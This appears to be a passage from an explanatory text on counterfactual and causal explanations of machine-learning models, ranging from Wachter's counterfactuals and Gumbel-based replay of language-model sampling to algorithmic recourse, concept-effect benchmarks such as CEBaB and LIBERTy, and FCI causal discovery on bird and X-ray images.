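Here x is the real input, x′ the altered one, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises straying from the real input. The algorithm starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, and repeats with larger values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It can get stuck at a local optimum, so the search is run from several random starting points and the closest result is kept.

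The distance has to make different units comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between feature k and its median. A change therefore counts as small if the feature varies a lot from person to person. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

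They tested three distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam (LSAT) score and their race. The question was what would give a student an average predicted grade. For one student with a below-average prediction, the answers were:

| Distance | Grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| (Real values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
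| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first answer is impossible, because grade averages normally end at about 4. The algorithm returned it because grades span a narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling even a huge change in the grade adds little to the distance. All three answers are true of the network, and only the distance measure determines which one the student receives.

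The algorithm also assigned students meaningless race values such as 0.3 until the researchers restricted the values to 0 or 1. After that, the counterfactuals for both Black students in the sample included changing their race to white, which showed that the network depended on race.

A similar search produces adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that a classifier nevertheless labels differently. Wachter and colleagues regard these as counterfactuals under another name. They suggest that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that an altered input must be possible as well as close. (Inputs unlike anything in the training data cause similar trouble for averages and attributions.)

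### Why no causal model?

This method treats the features as independent. Wachter and colleagues defend that choice partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. For a model of diabetes risk, someone would have to work out how the number of pregnancies, age and body mass index affect one another. Wachter and colleagues also argue that their counterfactual statements describe only what the trained model would have returned, which need not reflect reality, so the statements can be true without any knowledge of real-world causes.

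Another of their reasons is that people can use counterfactuals to check their own data for mistakes. Input interventions suit this use well. If the bank recorded four late payments when there were two, correcting the form changes that field and nothing else about the applicant, so the counterfactual gives exactly the score she should have received.

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one in future. Their argument works well for the first two aims. The third is harder, because a person who changes her actual circumstances, rather than just an entry on the application form, usually changes several features at once.

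### Infer, act, predict

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual in a structural causal model has three steps, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, set out as follows:

1. **Abduction:** use what actually happened to infer the background variables.
2. **Action:** replace the equation of the variable in question with the chosen value.
3. **Prediction:** solve the changed equations with the inferred background.

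We can work out in three steps what would have happened if the pupil with 5 hours of tuition and a mock mark of 55 had received 6 hours. First, we infer her talent from the facts (abduction). The mock mark is tuition plus talent, so her talent must be 50. Second, we set tuition to 6 (action). Third, we calculate the new marks (prediction). Her mock mark would have been 56, and both her predicted and her final mark would have been 62. If the facts had been compatible with several levels of talent, the first step would have given a probability for each, and the answer would have been a range of marks with probabilities.

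To find out what the school's model would have predicted if someone had typed 6 in the tuition field, we run the model once on the altered form. That run carries out the last two steps. The first step has nothing to infer, because nothing random happens between the form and the prediction. An explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues propose can therefore be exactly right about a deterministic model.

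### Replaying a sampled answer

With a language model that samples its output, an investigator does have something to infer, the random draw behind each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the model answers "approve" and the investigator wants to know whether it would have done so with a different prompt. Running the model on the edited prompt mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of new random draws.

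The solution is to separate the randomness from the rest of the computation. With the Gumbel-max trick, the sampler chooses the token with the largest value of

log p_t + g_t

where p_t is the probability of token t and g_t is a random number drawn from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. This selects each token with exactly probability p_t. Once the numbers g_t are fixed, the choice is deterministic.

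Suppose that "approve" has a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4, and that the draws are 0.2 and 0.5. The table gives log p_t + g_t for the original prompt and for two possible edits:

| Probabilities | "Approve" | "Refuse" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original) | −0.31 | −0.42 | approve |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.16 | −0.70 | approve |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.49 | −0.19 | refuse |

The first edit, an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024), raises the probability of "approve" from 0.6 to 0.7. It could not have changed this answer, because any draws that produce "approve" at 0.6 also produce it at 0.7. But with new draws, 30% of reruns would return "refuse", and the investigator might wrongly blame the edit. The second edit does change the answer for these particular draws.

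If nobody recorded the draws, the investigator has to infer them from the output, which is Pearl's first step. Many pairs of draws would have produced "approve" when its probability was 0.6, and five-sixths of them would still produce it at 0.5. So the best available answer is that the second edit had a one-in-six chance of changing the decision.

Even recorded draws are useful only to someone who knows how the sampler uses them. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of "approve", "refer" and "refuse" from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One sampler might lay the three probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the answer at a random point. If the point is 0.15, this sampler returns "refer" before the edit and "approve" after it. A Gumbel sampler that returned "refer" before the edit would always return it afterwards, because the probability of "refer" grew by the largest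 factor. Both samplers produce the same frequencies in every experiment, so no number of queries can show which counterfactual is true.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, accept that output probabilities do not determine the counterfactual, and justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its long use in research on human choice. Whoever runs the model can do better by reading or replacing the sampling code, but an outsider has to assume how the sampling works.

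Chatzi and colleagues built the Gumbel sampler into two language models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Ministral, and stored the state of the random number generator at every token. Reusing a single seed is not enough if the edited text has a different length, because the draws then fall on the wrong tokens. They altered one token in each of 2,000 answers, twice, and let the models write the rest. The new text was closer to the original when the models reused the old draws than when they used new ones. Small edits still had effects. When they renamed the heroine of a story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve, the next sentence stayed the same, but the plot soon changed and she was reunited with a lost love instead of losing everything.

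They also had the models generate fictional people for a census, then changed a person's sex and replayed the rest of the generation. With Llama 3, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. The original median incomes for men and women were identical, so comparing them would not have revealed the effect.

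Ravfogel and colleagues also apply the method to changes in the model itself. They edited the weights of GPT2-XL, an older language model, to make it place the Louvre in Rome. They then took existing sentences that put the museum in Paris, inferred the random draws behind them, and reused those draws to generate new sentences with the edited model. Only 54.6% of the new sentences placed the museum in Rome, and unrelated details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Comparing how often such details appear before and after the edit could show that they shift, but not how a particular sentence would have changed.

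Later work extends the replay to longer tasks. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) replays a language-model agent's own random draws under a changed instruction. This replay can be exact, but the randomness of the agent's environment has to be inferred using a model of that environment. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) compares outputs by meaning instead of token by token, which requires several samples from the model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates counterfactual versions of students' writing, adds a setting for how strongly the recorded draws pull the new text towards the original.

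### Changing the circumstances instead of the laws

The question "What if her mock mark had been 57 instead of 55?" can be read in more than one way. Pearl's second step overrides the equation for the mock mark, as if an examiner had added two marks, and keeps her tuition and talent as they were. Such an intervention affects only what is downstream of it (*Causality Without Causal Models*, 2025). But a teacher might be asking what sort of pupil would have earned 57. This is a backtracking counterfactual, which keeps every equation and changes the background conditions.

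| How the mock mark becomes 57 | Tuition | Talent | Predicted mark | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An examiner adds two marks | 5 | 50 | 62 | 60 |
| The pupil has more talent | 5 | 52 | 62 | 62 |
| The pupil has had more tuition | 7 | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| A little more of both | 6 | 51 | 63 | 63 |

The model predicts correctly for all three backtracked pupils, since they obey the same equations as the pupils in its training data. Its prediction is wrong only for the pupil whose mark the examiner changed. Backtracking therefore tends to avoid implausible inputs, but it requires a causal model and does not give a unique answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prefer backgrounds close to the actual one, which again requires choosing a distance. They do not see backtracking as a replacement for Pearl's method. Psychological experiments suggest that people switch between the two readings depending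 on context. Backtracking suits diagnosis, where the aim is to find what must have been different earlier.

De Aguas and Jullum (2026) argue in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that allowing the whole background to change can be too permissive. Suppose luck on the day of the final exam also affects the final mark. That luck has nothing to do with the mock, but full backtracking allows it to vary, which makes the answer needlessly uncertain. Full backtracking may also change something the person asking wants to keep fixed, such as age or place of birth.

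The proposed solution is for the analyst to list which background variables may change (the scope) and hold all others at their actual values. If only talent may change, the pupil's final mark is 62. If only tuition may change, it is 64. If only luck on the day of the final may change, the question has no answer, because no value of that luck could have produced a mock mark of 57. The analyst must separately choose a "kernel", a rule for how plausible each permitted change is.

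De Aguas and Jullum tried this on a classifier that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For 200 people with a negative prediction, they allowed only the background factors behind education to change. When they drew new values independently of the old ones, the prediction became positive with an average probability of 7.6%. In the cases where it did, education had almost always risen (99.6%), and working hours had often risen too (76.6%), because education affects hours in their causal model. Allowing everything to change raised the average probability of a positive prediction only to 8.9%.

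A kernel that kept the new background close to the old one reduced these two success rates to 3.2% and 5.1%, so the choice of kernel mattered more than the scope. Data on real people cannot determine the right kernel, because nobody observes the same person with two backgrounds. De Aguas and Jullum recommend reporting results for several kernels. They took the causal graph from earlier work on this dataset and did not establish that it was correct.

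### From explanation to advice

Suppose the pupil with a predicted mark of 60 wants a prediction of 62. The model adds her hours of tuition to her mock mark, so these inputs must rise by 2 in total. If the typical deviation is 1 hour for tuition and 5 marks for the mock, two more hours are a distance of 2 and two more marks are a distance of only 0.4. Under the recommended distance, the explanation is therefore "you would have got 62 if your mock mark had been 57".

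This is true, but it would be poor advice, because two extra marks from a generous examiner would leave her final mark at 60. The other explanation, two more hours of tuition, would make her pay for twice as much as she needs, because one real hour also raises her mock mark and so gets her to 62.

Researchers call advice on how to obtain a better decision algorithmic recourse. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that influence the data they later encounter, expresses it as a search over actions a instead of inputs:

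minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(a(x)) ≠ f(x)

where a(x) is the person's whole set of features after the action. Amir-Hossein Karimi, the author of *Position*, and his colleagues developed a causal version, in which an action is an intervention on a structural causal model and the model's equations determine how the other features respond. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), earlier theoretical work had shown that treating features as independent gives suboptimal recommendations, in cost as well as in whether they work. For the pupil, the causal calculation finds the one-hour solution that the search over forms misses.

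Causal recourse can still recommend an action that doesn't change the real outcome. König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, compares this to treating a symptom that helps diagnose a disease, which doesn't affect the disease itself. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. They call this gaming and distinguish it from improvement, which makes the person more likely to repay. König and colleagues had already proposed recommending only actions that improve the real outcome.

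Applicants may not care about the difference, since either route gets them the loan. But gaming tends to stop working once many people do it. If every pupil gets two unearned marks in the mock exam, all predictions are two marks too high. When the school retrains its model on the new data, the model learns to subtract two, and the predictions return to their earlier level. If every pupil instead takes another hour of tuition, predictions and final marks both rise by two, and the predictions stay higher after retraining.

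Avasarala and colleagues study this cycle mathematically. In their framework, a linear model scores people, each person takes the action that best balances a higher score against its cost, and the action changes both the person's features and the real outcome. They look for a stable model, which stays the same when retrained on the data that people's responses to it produce. They prove that repeated retraining reaches one if people's responses are not too strong. On credit data, models that accounted for causal responses gave people less incentive to manipulate features that do not affect repayment. The framework assumes that costs grow with the square of the effort and that the model's owner knows how every feature affects the others and the outcome, which few lenders know.

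### Many explanations for one decision

The pupil's form has infinitely many counterfactuals, because any changes that add up to two give a prediction of 62. Wachter and colleagues suggest providing several different counterfactuals, because a single one might mention only things a person cannot change.

Choosing a distance narrows the list, but Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, show that methods also disagree for reasons other than the choice of distance. They formulate nine properties one might want from a method and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. To illustrate two of these results, suppose a simple model approves an application only if exactly one of two boxes is ticked, so it refuses people who ticked neither or both.

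- No method can always find new values that guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are. For someone who ticked neither box, ticking the first helps only if the second stays blank.
- No method can always give everyone with the same decision the same non-empty explanation if it may list only values that differ from the person's own. One refused applicant needs to tick a box and another needs to untick one.

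The properties that can hold together lead to five types of counterfactual. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate them with a model that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach if the weather is hot. It chooses the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise, it chooses the cinema.

| Type | Example | Always available? |
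|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | The model never chooses the beach unless it is hot. | No |
| Local necessary | On this mild day with a climber, any other temperature would have ruled out the mountains. | No |
| Global sufficient | The model never chooses the mountains for someone who likes reading. | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | On this freezing day with a reader, heat would have ruled out the cinema, whatever the friend liked. | No |
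| Credulous sufficient | On this freezing day with a reader, a liking for skiing would have ruled out the cinema. | Yes |

Nearly all existing methods, including those that minimise a distance, produce the credulous type. This type always exists, but it guarantees the least. For example, the friend who likes skiing would still end up at the cinema on a mild day, and the applicant who needed two fewer late payments can rely on that explanation only if the rest of her form stays the same. Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons suit people better because they are shorter and cover many changes at once, but some decisions have no necessary reasons.

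Having many true explanations also gives power to whoever chooses among them. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. A lender required to give only one explanation could therefore mention late payments and omit race without stating anything false. To detect systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues recommend analyzing many decisions statistically instead of explaining individual ones.

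## Explaining by concepts instead of raw inputs

Late payments and hours of tuition are fields on a form, so an analyst can change one and run the model again. Suppose the bank also asks each applicant for a short letter, which a language model scores, and an applicant wants to know whether a more polite letter would have scored higher. The letter has no field for politeness, only a sequence of tokens. The analyst can change any token, but changing one rarely makes a letter polite, and rewriting the letter to be polite changes many at once.

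Images pose the same problem. Sani and colleagues trained a neural network to classify birds and explained its predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. Both methods highlighted the part of the picture that contained the bird. But highlighting a wing doesn't show whether its shape or its pattern mattered, because both occupy the same pixels. A pattern across thousands of pixels may decide the classification even though each pixel contributes almost nothing by itself.

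A concept is a feature that people can name, such as politeness or wing shape, but that is not an input of the model. Explanations in terms of concepts are closer to what people want to know, but they are harder to test by experiment. Setting a single input rules out confounding, but concepts occur alongside other content, so their effects can be confounded even though the analyst can still set every input. For example, polite letters may also be longer and better spelled, and the model may respond to the spelling.

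### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0) as

E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

To say what do(C = 1) means for something that is not an input, they assume a process g that produces the input:

X = g(C, other concepts, noise)

Setting C to 1 leaves the other concepts and the noise unchanged, and g then produces a new input for the model. For ordinary street photographs, g is the physical process that produces them, including the traffic, the light and the camera, but if a researcher pastes cars into photographs, g is the pasting procedure. These two processes can give different effects, so "the effect of cars on this classifier" is defined only once we specify how the cars get into the pictures. The definition also assumes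 that a concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is false for concepts that exclude each other.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the definition with pictures of a single bar, which is horizontal or vertical and red or green. They trained a network to recognise the orientation, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Repainting a bar did not change the network's output, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. But if both orientations are equally common, the network classifies 90% of green bars as vertical and only 10% of red ones, a gap of 80 percentage points that comes from the correlation between colour and orientation. TCAV, a popular method that looks for a concept's direction in the network's internal activations, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

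An analyst can estimate the effect without controlling g in three main ways: editing the input with a generative model, having a person or a language model rewrite it, or looking for a real input that resembles the original except for the concept.

### Editing images with a generative model

Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder. This network compresses each image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from that code, a class label and a concept label. They keep the code and switch the concept label to produce a pair of images that should differ only in the concept. One version of their method generates both images from a random code. The other compresses a real test image and rebuilds it with the concept switched.

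For the bars, they could repaint the originals and so knew the true effect of colour:

| Share of red bars (horizontal / vertical) | True effect | Both images generated | Real image altered | Difference in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

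Generating both images gave estimates within 0.05 of the truth, while the difference in the records was always too large. Altering real images recovered only about half the effect in two of the datasets and almost none in the last. The results were similar for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. When the object appeared in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, its true effect was 0.69. Generating both images gave an estimate of 0.65, and altering real images gave 0.35.

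Nobody knows the true effect of blonde hair on a gender classifier for photographs of celebrities, so Goyal and colleagues compared their estimates with those from another image generator, StarGAN. The estimates were close, but this is weaker evidence than a match with a known effect, because two generators can learn the same correlations from similar photographs. If most bicycles in the training photographs appear next to cars, a generator may add a car when someone asks for a bicycle, and the estimated effect of the bicycle then includes the effect of the car.

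Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. In an experiment with coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 or so. The second adds a meaningless label to images at random. This label should have no effect, and its measured effect was 0.003. A generator that fails either check is probably unusable, but one that passes both may still mix up bicycles and cars.

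When one concept affects another, it is unclear how much an edit should change. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, argue that edits should follow the causal graph among the concepts. If ageing makes grey hair more likely, an edit that makes someone older should sometimes make their hair grey too. Goyal and colleagues' definition would keep the hair as it is. The first kind of edit measures the total effect of age on the prediction and the second measures its direct effect, so the analyst has to choose which effect to measure before judging how well the editor works.

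Parafita and Vitrià also require such an editor to start from the original image, so that details outside the causal graph survive, and to produce an image with all the requested concept values. The number of changed pixels is a poor test of similarity, since a correct edit may change many of them. They concluded that the image generators of the time did not meet these requirements.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* applies the same approach to single images. It calculates the probability that adding a concept would have been enough to change the prediction:

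P(Ŷ_do(C=1) = 1 | C = 0, Ŷ = 0)

This requires the equations that connect the concepts. If the analyst knows only part of them, the answer is a range of probabilities instead of one number.

### Rewriting and matching restaurant reviews

When the inputs are text, people can edit the concepts by hand. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that each edit changed one of four concepts: food, service, ambiance or noise. Each concept could be positive, negative or absent. For example, a review that praised the lobster but complained about the waiter might be rewritten to praise both. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the concept had the intended value. Workers also rated each text overall from one to five stars.

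Running a model on both versions of a review gives the effect of the edit on that review's prediction, f(edited) − f(original). Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the star rating. The average effects of changing a concept from negative to positive were:

| Concept | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
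| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Food and noise affected BERT about as much as they affected people, but service and ambiance affected BERT more. The two sets of effects rank in the same order but differ in size, although Abraham and colleagues call them well aligned.

The dataset was mainly meant to test explanation methods, which had to estimate the individual effects without seeing the human edits. Abraham and colleagues compared six established methods with a simple form of matching. To estimate the effect of better service in a review, this baseline picks another real review that has good service and matches the original on the other three concepts, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. The baseline did best overall, and only two of the six methods reached the top result on any of the three error measures.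 The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline used the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four concepts, while several of its competitors, including TCAV, used neither.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT do the rewriting in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. They measured how far each method's estimates were from the effects of the human edits, averaged over 24 concept changes and five explained models. ChatGPT with a few examples in its prompt had an error of 0.30. A much smaller model they trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The simple matching baseline had an error of 0.58, and picking a random review with the desired concept value gave 0.66. Averaging over ten rewrites or matches instead of one reduced every method's error.

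Matching needs no language model at explanation time and was up to 1,000 times faster, so Gat and colleagues tried to improve it. They used ChatGPT only during training, to teach a smaller network to place a review close to rewrites that change the right concept and far from rewrites that change a wrong one. Matching with this network had an error of 0.52, which fell to 0.09 when they added the human edits to the pool of candidates. The network could evidently pick out a good match, but the pool of real reviews seldom contained one.

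The prompt also had to specify which concepts ChatGPT should hold fixed, and these depend on the causal graph. The prompt should hold confounders of the chosen concept fixed. If the analyst wants the total effect, the prompt should let mediators (the concepts through which the chosen concept acts) change.

Gat and colleagues also propose order-faithfulness as a minimum standard for explanations. A method meets it if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first concept's true effect is larger. They prove that methods using approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, and that adding a suitable hidden confounder can make a method that uses only observed data fail it. The first proof relies on approximate counterfactuals producing the same average prediction as a true intervention, which is not guaranteed with any real editor.

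*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) allows for an imperfect editor and proves that the ranking of concepts stays correct if the editor's errors are small enough. For instance, if two concepts have true effects of 0.30 and 0.20, they will be ranked correctly as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.05. The method explains models of time series, such as recordings of long jumpers' movements. It learns its concepts from the data, so it doesn't need human labels, but someone still has to work out what each concept means.

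### A benchmark with known counterfactuals

In the restaurant data, the correct answer is what a human editor wrote. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead generates texts by a fully specified process, which can be rerun with one concept changed. The texts are interviews with nurses about violence at work, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. Each dataset has a causal graph of at least eight concepts, with an equation for each concept. The language model GPT-4o turns the concept values into a text of about 300 words. A randomly chosen persona and template supply other details. GPT-4o always picks the most probable next token, so the same concept values, persona and template produce the same text.

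In the interviews, for example, a nurse's department depends on gender and race:

D = round(0.5·G + 0.4·R + 0.4 + noise)

G is 1 for men and 0 for women, R is 0 for African American nurses, and D is 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. If the noise for an African American man is 0.8, his value is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. To find the counterfactual for a woman, the program keeps the noise and sets G to 0, which gives 1.2 and rounds to 1. GPT-4o then rewrites the interview for a woman in intensive care. Changing only the pronouns would have left her in psychiatry.

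Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models. They measured error with the same kind of average as Gat and colleagues. They also reported an ordering score, which is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly orders the effects of two concept changes. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error, restaurant reviews (Gat and colleagues) | Error, generated texts (Toker and colleagues) | Ordering score, generated texts |
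|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a network trained to predict the outcome | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Rewriting had been the best method on the reviews, but on the generated texts it had the highest error of the four, and its ordering was no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they edit as people do, with small changes to the wording. If so, agreement with human editors would show that the models are good at imitating them, not that they are good at finding causal effects.

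That is plausible, but the new benchmark also favours matching. The rewriter, Gemini 1.5 Pro, never saw the equations, so it had to guess whether and in which direction a nurse's gender affects their department. Newer language models might guess better. The candidates for matching were artificial data that followed the same equations as the test cases. Matching would have a similar advantage for a bank with thousands of real letters, but not for an outsider with ten.

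The two benchmarks also measure different effects. The crowdworkers held everything but one concept constant, whereas the generated counterfactuals include the consequences of the change. If rewriting failed because it neglected these consequences, prompts that mention them should help. Toker and colleagues tested four prompts on the job applications and report that the best one named the mediators and confounders. But in their own figures, telling Gemini to hold all the other concepts fixed gave a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a better ordering score (0.58 against 0.54). Allowing Gemini to change the mediators evidently didn't help it change them correctly.

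The results for matching are inconsistent too. Toker and colleagues describe their results as similar to the earlier ones, but the network trained to predict the outcome did best on their generated texts and no better than random matching on the reviews. It may have failed on the reviews because such a network treats reviews with similar ratings as similar. It would then match a two-star review with bad food to a two-star review with good food, and the effect of food would seem to disappear. This does not explain why the method worked so well on the generated texts. For now, success on one benchmark is poor evidence that a method will work on another.

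Toker and colleagues also used their counterfactuals to measure how strongly the models respond to demographic concepts. In the job applications, GPT-4o's predictions changed by 0.21 with gender and 0.36 with age, where the equations implied changes of 0.37 and 0.91. Toker and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to training against bias. However, GPT-4o had never been trained on these texts, so there was no reason to expect its predictions to match the equations. In the interviews, it responded more strongly to race (0.72) than the equations implied (0.48).

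### When an edit changes only one concept

An edit is a clean intervention on a concept if it changes that concept and affects the prediction in no other way, but an edit can fail either condition. Thirteen annotators checked LIBERTy's generated texts and found nearly all the intended concept values in the interviews and symptom reports, but only 85% of them in the job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive content. If a text does not mention the applicant's race, changing the race in the instructions may barely change the text, and the model being explained then seems insensitive to race.

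Unintended changes are harder to notice. The measured effect of an edit is the effect of the concept plus the effect of everything else the editor changed. Averaging over many edits removes random side effects, but not consistent ones, such as corrected spelling. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. It uses a second rewrite to reverse the first. If the first rewrite had changed only the intended attribute, the second should restore the original distribution of scores.

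Suppose a curt letter to the bank scores 60. A language model makes it polite, which adds 4 points, and also corrects the spelling, which adds 3, so the new letter scores 67. Comparing it with the original gives a naive estimate of 7 for the effect of politeness. The analyst then asks the language model to make the polite letter curt again. The spelling stays correct, and the letter scores 63. Comparing the two rewritten letters gives the right answer, 67 − 63 = 4, because both have the corrected spelling. The estimate is wrong if the second rewrite has other side effects that change the score. If it also cut a sentence worth 2 points, the letter would score 61 and the estimate would be 6.

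The instruction can be ambiguous. "Make this letter more polite" might lead an editor to add thanks or to remove a complaint, and the model may respond differently to each edit. *RATE* treats such ambiguity as unavoidable, since a different instruction changes a different attribute. An analyst should report the instruction along with the effect.

Some physical changes come close to clean edits. Sani and colleagues describe a study of skin-cancer detection that used pictures of the same lesions with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting substantially changed how likely a commercial network was to call a lesion cancerous. Because the lesions were the same, the change is hard to attribute to anything else.

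The other example is less conclusive. Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. After someone crudely lightened the skin in the picture, the label became "monocular". This suggests that skin colour affected the label, but the recolouring may also have changed the contrast and texture, and it was only one picture. Google apologised and revised the service, but denied there was evidence of systematic bias related to skin tone.

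### Learning a causal graph from observation

Sani and colleagues collect many unedited inputs with the model's prediction for each, have people label the concepts in every input, and look for a causal graph that explains the associations between the concepts and Ŷ. The final version of their paper (2025) is for analysts who can query a model but not look inside it. They argue that other causal methods either explain predictions by pixels or assume that nothing confounds the features and the prediction, an assumption they consider unrealistic for concepts.

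Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train the model on the raw inputs, such as pixels, and record its predictions.
2. Run a causal discovery algorithm called FCI on the concepts and the predictions, with the constraint that a prediction cannot cause the content of an image.
3. Read off which concepts have arrows into Ŷ.

FCI begins by connecting every pair of variables. It deletes a connection if the two variables are independent, or become independent once it takes some of the others into account. The remaining pattern limits which way the arrows can point. FCI allows for hidden common causes, so it uses several kinds of edge between a concept Z and the prediction:

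| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction. |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z does not cause the prediction, but the two share a hidden common cause. |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z causes the prediction, or they share a hidden common cause, or both. |
| No edge | Z and the prediction are independent, possibly after taking other concepts into account. |

A simulation by Sani and colleagues shows how observation can distinguish a cause from a feature that is correlated with the outcome only through confounding. They generated 5,000 black-and-white images containing various combinations of vertical bars, horizontal bars, circles and rectangles. Each image had a response that depended only on vertical bars and circles. By their equations, the probability of the response is 38% if an image has neither, 78% with only a circle, 88% with only a vertical bar and 98% with both. Horizontal bars and circles make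 rectangles more likely, and images with a horizontal bar are less likely to have a vertical one.

A neural network learned to predict the response from the pixels with 81% accuracy, which is about as good as any model could do because the response is partly random. Sani and colleagues deliberately left circles off the list of concepts, as a human expert might, and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the predictions. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and ruled out rectangles.

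Horizontal bars make rectangles more likely, so if rectangles caused the prediction, horizontal bars would also be associated with it, even among images that all have a vertical bar or all lack one. They are not, so rectangles cannot be a cause. The prediction cannot cause rectangles either, because it cannot put a rectangle into an image. Yet rectangles and predictions remain associated whatever the other listed shapes are, so they must share a cause that is missing from the list, which is the circle. FCI therefore drew a double-headed arrow between rectangles and Ŷ.

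### Birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues ran a test on real photographs of birds, in which people had labelled 312 attributes. They grouped the species into nine classes, kept 3,538 images so that the classes were of similar size, and merged the attributes into 26. The network classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often each attribute appeared as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable, followed by tail shape. Most other attributes had no stable connection to the prediction, which suggested to them that the network relied on a few features.

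The X-ray test was much smaller, with 120 images of patients with pneumonia and 119 controls. The concepts were seven findings that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. The network's accuracy was 74.55% on about 50 test images, with a standard error of around six percentage points. Across 100 resampled datasets, the findings most consistently identified as possible causes of a pneumonia prediction were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and effusion (fluid around it). Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because doctors associate these findings with pneumonia.

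However, the choice of controls makes the result hard to interpret. The controls were images whose reports mentioned no findings, so all seven findings occurred only in patients with pneumonia. Any network that predicted pneumonia better than chance would tend to give higher scores to images with findings, whatever features it relied on. This effect would be clearest for the most common findings. Resampling cannot correct the problem, because every resampled dataset has the same kind of controls.

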